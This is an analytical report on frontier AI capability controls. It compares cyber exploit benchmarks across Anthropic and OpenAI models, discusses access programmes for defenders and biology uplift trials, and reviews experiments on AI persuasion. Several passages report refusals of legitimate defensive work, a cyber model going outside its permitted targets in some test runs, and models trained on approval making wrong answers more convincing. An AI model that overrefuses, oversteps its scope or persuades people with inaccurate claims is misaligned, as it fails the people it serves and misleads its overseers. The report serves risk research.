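Opus 4.8 moved a third of the way in general capability, more than half the way on the easier cyber tasks, and only a ninth of the way on producing working Firefox exploits. This fits the idea that the early stages of an attack depend on general ability while the last ones need practice. A simpler explanation is also possible, because success at a very hard task often stays near zero until a model is almost good enough and then climbs quickly. Any model at this level might therefore have shown the same pattern, whether or not its training included cyber tasks.

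### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. This does not rule out the model learning security skills in other ways. Ordinary programming practice includes tracking down crashes, which is also part of looking for exploitable flaws. The statement also covers only tasks, so Opus 5 may have learned plenty from security writing in its pretraining data.

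Anthropic ran its capability tests with safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and must find a flaw without hints, then exploit it as far as possible. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model found and must turn one into a working exploit, without some of the browser's usual protections in place. ExploitBench is a similar test using 41 repaired flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and complete a simulated operation with many dependent stages.

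| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of the program's execution | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial progress in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

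Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5 but produced 59 per cent as many working Firefox exploits. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic describes this difference as deliberate.

The Firefox result is the best evidence for it. The OSS-Fuzz counts of full control, 4 and 13, are so small that two equally good models would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The near-tie in finding flaws may also be partly a ceiling effect. Mythos Preview had already found something in 76.7 per cent of the targets, and the rest may be so hard that the test can no longer separate strong models.

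### How much the omission held back

Anthropic trained both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains. A developer who leaves a dangerous skill out of training but keeps improving related skills should expect the next model to regain some of it.

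Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 5 gives a rough idea of how long a lag might last. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about three and a half months before releasing Opus 5, which slightly outperformed it on ExploitBench, averaging 10.14 points against 9.90, and at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. (The two ExploitBench results come from separate rounds of testing, but Opus 4.8 scored almost the same in both.) Opus 5 still trailed on working Firefox exploits, at 52.4 per cent against 70.8, and took full control of 4 OSS-Fuzz targets against 12. The lag therefore lasted at most about three and a half months on some measures and longer on others. A lag of that length could give defenders enough time to repair many flaws if they started at once.

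The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found hardly any lag. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to cross from a set starting point to a stated goal. On an office network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considers comparable to the results of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. No model has completed Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did. On Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished.

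AISI concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, and that the three models are about equally capable of this. These results may differ from those of Anthropic's exploit tests partly because AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A persistent model that keeps track of a long task can probably get far on these ranges without being exceptional at writing new exploits. If so, leaving out cyber tasks did little to limit the model's ability to carry out an important kind of attack.

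This explanation doesn't account for CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations and on which Opus 5 was well behind. The results may differ because monitoring in the CyScenarioBench networks responds to the intruder, while monitoring in AISI's only records detections. Chance may also contribute, since eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent, and AISI's test could easily miss a moderate gap.

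Anthropic did not rely on the omission as a safeguard. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in some cases, so the company gave it much the same blocks as Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. The exception is that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code.

### Other explanations for the gap

Mythos 5 may simply be a bigger model than Opus 5. Anthropic hasn't published either model's parameter count, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *Behold Mythos!*. But customers pay twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Opus 5, which suggests that Fable 5 costs more to run. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks that most tasks don't need a Mythos-type model, and he attributes Opus 5's weakness at attacks only partly to the missing training. If writing exploits does need one, Mythos 5 would have been ahead even if Opus 5 had received that training.

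A small difference in general reliability could also look like a large difference in exploitation. Suppose a working exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish in 90 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 94 per cent of the time will finish in 54 per cent. Those results are close to the two models' actual Firefox scores, although the example assumes a gap of only five percentage points per step. Finding a flaw takes fewer steps, so the models would look nearly equal at that task.

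Two comparisons suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models on Doing Life, which has 23 steps. It also matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes did slightly better, although a general shortfall should have shown up there too. The biology comparison is rough, because Anthropic has other evidence that Mythos 5 is the stronger model in that field, and a biology test may not require a long chain of steps.

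The effort allowed during testing probably matters less. A model's effort setting controls how much work it puts into an answer, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* charts how the model's performance changes with that setting, so a comparison at a single setting could favour one model. On ExploitBench, prompting Opus 5 to continue whenever it stopped early raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 points, still short of Mythos 5's 10.80. A time limit can also hide a gap. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws, when each model had two hours per flaw. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 is faster, so it may have done more work in that time. Anthropic also ran the test with six hours per flaw but doesn't make the same claim for that limit.

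The largest unknown is what Mythos 5 trained on. *Behold Mythos!* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 may largely reflect practice on cyber tasks if Mythos 5 trained on many of them. But if it trained on none, leaving such tasks out of Opus 5's training can't explain the gap.

In September, Opus 5 still trailed Anthropic's best model on cyber tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it covers, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. But Mythos 5.1 is newer than Opus 5 and stronger in most other subjects too, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of leaving out cyber tasks.

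### The missing twin

Anthropic could settle much of this with an experiment it has not published. It would post-train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with cyber tasks and the other with the same amount of other programming work, and give both the same tests. If the copy without cyber tasks produced working Firefox exploits in 52 per cent of attempts and the copy with them did so in 85 per cent, leaving out the tasks would explain nearly all of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. If the copy with cyber tasks reached only 55 per cent, leaving them out would explain very little. The researchers who filtered pretraining data made similar comparisons, but with far smaller models.

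A twin would also show how quickly someone could put the skill back. With GRPO, the training method described earlier, a model learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. If a model's chance of success were the same on every attempt at a Firefox exploit, about half of Opus 4.8's groups of eight attempts would include both, compared with 99 per cent of Opus 5's. Both shares would be lower in reality, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, but they still show that a model without cyber practice becomes easier to train for cyberattacks as its general ability rises. That matters little while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself. If someone stole them, or if a developer left cyber practice out of a model and published its weights, the missing practice might be fairly easy to supply.

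## Skills that serve attack and defence alike

While Anthropic was leaving cybersecurity practice out of the training of some of its models, OpenAI was training versions of its models to be better at cybersecurity and offering them to defenders. Both companies face the same problem, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or break in. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use for this reason.

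In international relations, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can also refer to how likely attacks are or how much damage they do, and argues that knowing what would help the defender matters more than knowing which side is ahead. For software, the balance depends mostly on who finds a flaw first, how quickly a repair reaches vulnerable machines, and who has the source code.

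### From a flaw to a repaired machine

Suppose a software company and an attacker find the same flaw on the same day. The company publishes a patch that removes the flaw after 2 days, and the attacker has an exploit ready after 5. But customers install the patch on day 30 on average. If each unpatched machine is equally likely to get the patch on any given day, about 90 per cent are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready, and machines are exposed for an average of 25 days.

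| Change to the example | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|
| None | 25 days |
| The company writes the patch on the first day | 23 days |
| The attacker needs 1 day instead of 5 | 29 days |
| Customers install the patch twice as fast | 11 days |
| The company finds the flaw 30 days before the attacker | 9 days |
| The attacker finds the flaw 30 days before the company | 55 days |

A model that writes patches instantly would barely help these customers, whereas faster installation would more than halve their exposure. Finding the flaw a month early helps even more, but only if the attacker doesn't learn about it from the patch, which shows where the flaw was. If attackers can study the patch and have an exploit three days later, finding the flaw early no longer helps and the exposure is 25 days again. Installing the patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

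### When both sides get better models

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in cybersecurity, extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and at first, more searching mostly turns up flaws that the other side hasn't seen. But a program has a limited number of flaws, and a thorough defender eventually finds nearly all of them.

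Better models have much the same effect as more investment, as in the earlier example of a program with 20 flaws. But that example assumed the owner installs every repair. If the owner never installs one repair in ten, and each side's model finds 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 18 per cent.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises this problem for organisations that lag behind in security. The part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that favours defenders assumes that companies invest in defence. A browser maker may therefore gain the advantage while a small hospital with old equipment remains at a disadvantage, even if both have access to the same model. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI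 Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Cheaper access helps such organisations find flaws, but they also need staff who can shut down a machine and update it.

### How much specialised training adds

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra further trained to find, exploit and help repair software flaws. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated highly severe. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown.

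These totals don't show what the specialised training contributed, because OpenAI hasn't given matching totals for Astra. OpenAI compares the 948 with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July, using the same testing system, but the difference reflects both a newer general model and the extra training. Pairs of models from the same generation are more informative.

| Test | General model | Cyber version |
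|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 generation | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 generation | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym, GPT-6 generation | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Finding flaws in websites without their source code, GPT-6 generation | 32% | 40.3% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the website result comes from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt its version of ExploitGym in between, so the two ExploitGym rows aren't comparable. Within each row, the cyber version scores 6 to 14 percentage points higher.

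The middle generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did less well. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. It also trailed Sol on the harder ExploitBench, though by less when each model had 600 turns than when each had 300. Specialist training evidently improved some skills and slightly weakened others.

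The new versions differ far more in how often they refuse requests. When OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2 per cent with the external filters removed, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra refused every one, even when accessed through a programme for defenders. These results measure propensity, and anyone who read them as measures of capability would greatly overestimate the effect of specialised training.

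Refusals might also explain part of the smaller gaps, but probably not all of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reports that OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks Astra didn't refuse. There is less evidence from outside OpenAI. Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, which suggests that the extra training matters less on tests OpenAI didn't design.

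A new general model adds more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the UK's AISI later tested both models and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Astra completed all 11 runs that weren't cut short, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, and Sol completed none. A configuration error had given the two Astra models more internal access than AISI intended, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside.

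Specialised models can therefore lose their lead quickly. GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on 10 August, scored 32.1 per cent on the rebuilt ExploitGym. Astra, which began rolling out on 3 September, scored ten percentage points higher without the specialised training. On some tasks, a developer who trains a model specially for defenders may be giving them only abilities that the next general model would have brought within weeks.

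However, Astra may already have had plenty of cyber practice in its ordinary training. These pairs show what more practice adds to a model that is already strong, and the first round may have added much more. They can't replace the twin experiment on Opus 5 that Anthropic has not published.

The further training did make the model better at staying within the permitted area, which defenders need. A hospital that hires someone to test its network, for example, doesn't want the tester to touch a neighbouring clinic's systems. In a test with a tempting target outside the permitted area, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent.

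### Whether repairs keep up

The Linux study shows how many steps separate suspecting a flaw from fixing it. The agents reported 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. In 1,169 cases they built an exploit that lets someone who can already run ordinary programs on a machine take full control of it. The researchers then grouped cases that the same patch would fix, which left 948 separate flaws. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* puts the cost of the whole run at about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw.

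Ten days later, the Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws and had patches waiting for another 43. At 61 every ten days, fixing all 948 would take about five months. They may well go faster, since OpenAI sent candidate patches with the 304 most critical findings, and the early fixes had to pass a fresh manual check. But a fix in the main version of Linux protects a server only after a distributor has packaged it and the server's owner has installed it. Firefox fixes reach users more directly because browsers usually update themselves, and Mozilla had already corrected more than 60 of OpenAI's findings.

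OpenAI's earlier work on volunteer-maintained software also turned up problems faster than they were fixed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked on 19 open-source projects, identifying hundreds of problems and merging dozens of patches. Many findings were still going through private disclosure.

Evidence about the wider trend is mixed. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* also cites figures from Google's threat researchers showing that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number attackers exploited had risen similarly. If defenders were simply finding flaws before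 attackers did, exploitation should have risen more slowly than disclosures.

Until recently, the models themselves gave defenders some advantage. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this might change as offensive skill improved. Four months later, GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol had.

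### Giving defenders the first turn

When training can't separate a skill's defensive use from its offensive use, a company can still choose who gets the skill first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *OpenAI launches a less restricted GPT-5.4 Cyber model*. The model found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. Anthropic reported that the oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system whose developers patched the flaw before the report. Fixing such flaws is a good use of a head start because the fixes last.

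One company's restraint gave a head start of less than a month before another released a similar skill. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10, but with so few runs the difference is not meaningful. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from the user. Any limits on ordinary GPT-5.5 accounts may still have preserved some of the lead.

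OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models for people whose job includes simulating attacks. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions.

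Many defenders still complain about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates across frontier models. In Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, security professionals said that refusals hampered their work, while attackers could take open-weight models, which anyone can download, and remove the refusals.

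The complaint is partly right. Restricting a frontier model wastes the lead it was supposed to give defenders, though it doesn't put them behind attackers, since both can use the same open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Defenders whose requests the model refuses can't use it to prepare during that time, and once a comparable open model is out, nobody can recall the copies.

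Looser access carries its own risk, as one of Fernholz's examples shows. Max Justicz, a startup founder who looks for flaws as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine software in which he had once found a bug. Two hours later, the model had found a way for an attacker to take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw, and the maintainers released a patch. He says he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A stricter check would make joining harder for a criminal, but might also have kept Justicz out. He thinks OpenAI has since made Blue worse at finding flaws.

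### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but not compiled binaries, a rule that doesn't require checking who the user is. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a binary is the machine-readable version that customers receive. The company that sells a program has both, while an outsider often has only the binary. Allowing work on source code therefore mainly helps people who can repair the flaws they find.

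The rule does little for open-source software such as Linux and Firefox, since attackers can read that code too, but open code needn't favour attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and many programmers can help to fix them. An army gains less from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it. Swire's argument predates models that can search a whole program cheaply, and it assumes that someone is available to fix the flaws.

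Some defenders also need to analyse binaries, because malware rarely comes with its source code and a hospital can't demand the source code of every device it buys. OpenAI lets verified professionals use GPT-5.4-Cyber to analyse compiled programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. A developer could let everyone use its model to analyse source code but only vetted users to analyse binaries, though anyone not yet vetted when an attack begins would get help more slowly.

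### Why biology is harder to defend

Knowledge of how a virus interacts with the immune system can help to design a vaccine, and some of it could also help to build a weapon. Software skills also serve both attack and defence, but biological defences take longer to reach people. A company can copy a patch to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and someone to give each injection.

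A head start therefore removes a smaller share of the exposure than it does in software. In the software example, finding a flaw 30 days early cut the average exposure from 25 days to 9. If a medical countermeasure takes 300 days to reach people and an attack becomes possible after 60, a 30-day lead shortens the exposure from 240 days to 210. Defenders gain more from measures they can prepare before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, such as screening DNA orders or improving ventilation.

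A better model may not make up for the delay. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. It also notes that defenders can't rely on having the better model in a field where performance is near its ceiling, since everyone's models will soon be about equally good. The outcome then depends on whether the field favours attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attack and that AI may increase that advantage.

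It is less clear how much models help an attacker in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of the question. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks relevant to dual-use biology. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

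This result is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The percentages correspond to about four people finishing in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is compatible with the models having made novices less successful, and also with their having nearly doubled the completion rate.

The trial with novices does show that a model's high benchmark scores don't guarantee it can make a novice competent in the laboratory. Frontier models already outscored experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But a novice also has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and have steady hands, which written tests don't measure. Trained biologists already have those skills, so a trial with novices can't show how much a model would help them.

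Newer evaluations support more caution, but they don't measure the same thing. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as "High" in biological and chemical risk and added safeguards. That classification is the company's judgement about what the models might enable, and it can be correct even if most novices would still fail in the lab. To find out whether a year of progress has changed the result, researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models and enough participants, or with easier tasks that more people finish.

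## Whether persuasion can be held back

Persuasion helps honest and dishonest speakers alike, and the earlier comparison of five capabilities suggested holding it back. A developer can choose not to train a model to persuade, but experiments suggest this would remove only a small part of the skill. Chatbots persuade people mainly by quickly supplying a lot of relevant information, which is also why people find them useful.

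### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion as a change in people's stated opinions or behaviour. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rate it again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group that has no persuasive conversation, because people may change their rating for other reasons, such as thinking about the question a second time. If average agreement rises from 50 to 61 after the conversation and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 9 points. Nearly everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have changed their minds completely. To measure behaviour, researchers can replace the second rating with a choice, such as how much of a small payment to give to charity.

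To do well in such a test, a model has to write fluently, know the subject, work out what the listener thinks, and choose the argument most likely to change the listener's mind. A useful assistant also needs fluency, knowledge and some understanding of its listener, since a tutor has to notice what a pupil has misunderstood. But it could do without practice at choosing whichever argument changes minds. The more this practice adds to the other abilities, the more a developer would achieve by leaving it out.

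### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured several of these contributions separately. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
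| Selecting each reply for persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting each reply for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using information about the listener | 0.4 |

The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked one. With the predictor, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, roughly as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because the predictor is separate from the model that writes the replies, anyone with enough data on past conversations could add one to a model whose developer never trained it to persuade.

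Personalisation helped little. The researchers gave some models a person's age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion, but no method of personalisation added more than a point. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. One was appealing to the listener's moral values, and the other was drawing out their views at length before arguing.

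The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the number of claims accounted for about 75 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasion between experimental conditions.

Models became less accurate when they were made to supply more information. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was prompted to give facts and evidence. A model that has to produce more claims may run out of reliable ones. False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large open model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

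### AI against debaters and fundraisers

If the amount of information matters most, AI should have an advantage over even very skilled people, who are limited by how fast they can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments concerned political opinions and used commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, prompted to argue using information.

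| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people tested was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

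When researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters and only tied with them. Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides. True claims were no more persuasive than false ones, and listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

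The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is better established.

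All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and with paid participants. Canvassers might do better in person, and a friend or family doctor might do better still. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants were offered another chance to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. However, a campaign that talks to people the day before an election doesn't need the effect to last, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

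### What a developer could leave out

The AI that beat the debaters consisted of ordinary commercial models with a prompt. A developer can't leave the prompt out, because users write their own. A developer could leave out special training for persuasion, but that might not make a frontier model much less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, selecting replies added 0.6 points for commercial models, while the average effect across all conditions was 9.4. Special training could add more than that, because the researchers only chose among replies the models already produced. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a frontier model directly for changing minds might teach it to write replies it would otherwise never try.

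Most of the remaining skill comes from knowledge and fluency, and data filtering can't easily remove it. Rewarding a model for clear explanations, the alternative suggested earlier for doctors, wouldn't avoid the problem either. It would teach the model to give people relevant information they can follow, which is much the same thing that made the AI persuasive in these experiments.

Ordinary post-training gives a developer more room to limit persuasion. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o probably used about the same training computation, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the estimate in the table, getting that gain from scale alone would take more than a hundred times as much computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Persuasiveness therefore isn't closely tied to general capability among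 commercial models, although it did rise with scale among open models with identical post-training, as most skills do.

The newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. A developer who had tested both for persuasion could have preferred the older version for both reasons, though it might have meant giving up other improvements. The most practical way to hold persuasion back may be to run the standard experiment on several candidate versions and investigate what changed in training if persuasiveness rises without explanation.

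Another option is to limit how fast a model can argue. Short, slow replies reduced the AI's persuasiveness to human level, but listeners felt they had learned less, so few people would want an assistant that always worked this way. A company could apply the limit only when its model is arguing about politics, if it could recognise such conversations reliably. Like other restrictions on access, the limit wouldn't bind anyone running an open model.

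### Whether training on approval teaches persuasion

Developers may also unintentionally train models to persuade. They often reward replies that users or paid raters like, and a rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by whether it seems right. For example, a model might get half of its answers wrong, with raters approving of 80 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve of 60 per cent of them, its overall approval rises from 60 to 70 per cent although it is no more accurate.

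Some indirect evidence supports this. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Raters who reacted the same way would reward both. GPT-4o also became more persuasive and less accurate between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. But OpenAI's post-training methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether user approval, a different writing style or something else caused the change.

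Training on user approval could also teach a model to agree with people instead of persuading them, because users who like hearing that they are right reward agreement. A model that always agrees gets no practice at changing minds. Such training may therefore make a model better at defending its own answers without making it better at changing views people already hold. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on users' ratings and another on ratings from experts who had checked every claim, then compare them in the standard persuasion experiment.

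### How developers treat persuasion

The beta version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's process for tracking dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

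In this report's terms, OpenAI moved from measuring a capability to managing propensity and access. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category must have sufficient safeguards before release, but no level of persuasive skill now triggers that requirement. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which of these criteria persuasion doesn't meet.

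Persuasion certainly meets the criterion of being measurable, and measuring it is cheap. Listeners in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, so 2,000 sessions of 20 minutes, half of them in a control group, would cost about £8,000 in pay. OpenAI has a better case on the last criterion, because the effects of persuasion fade within months and people can change their minds back. But an election result stands even if voters regret it a month later, and a victim of fraud may never recover the money.

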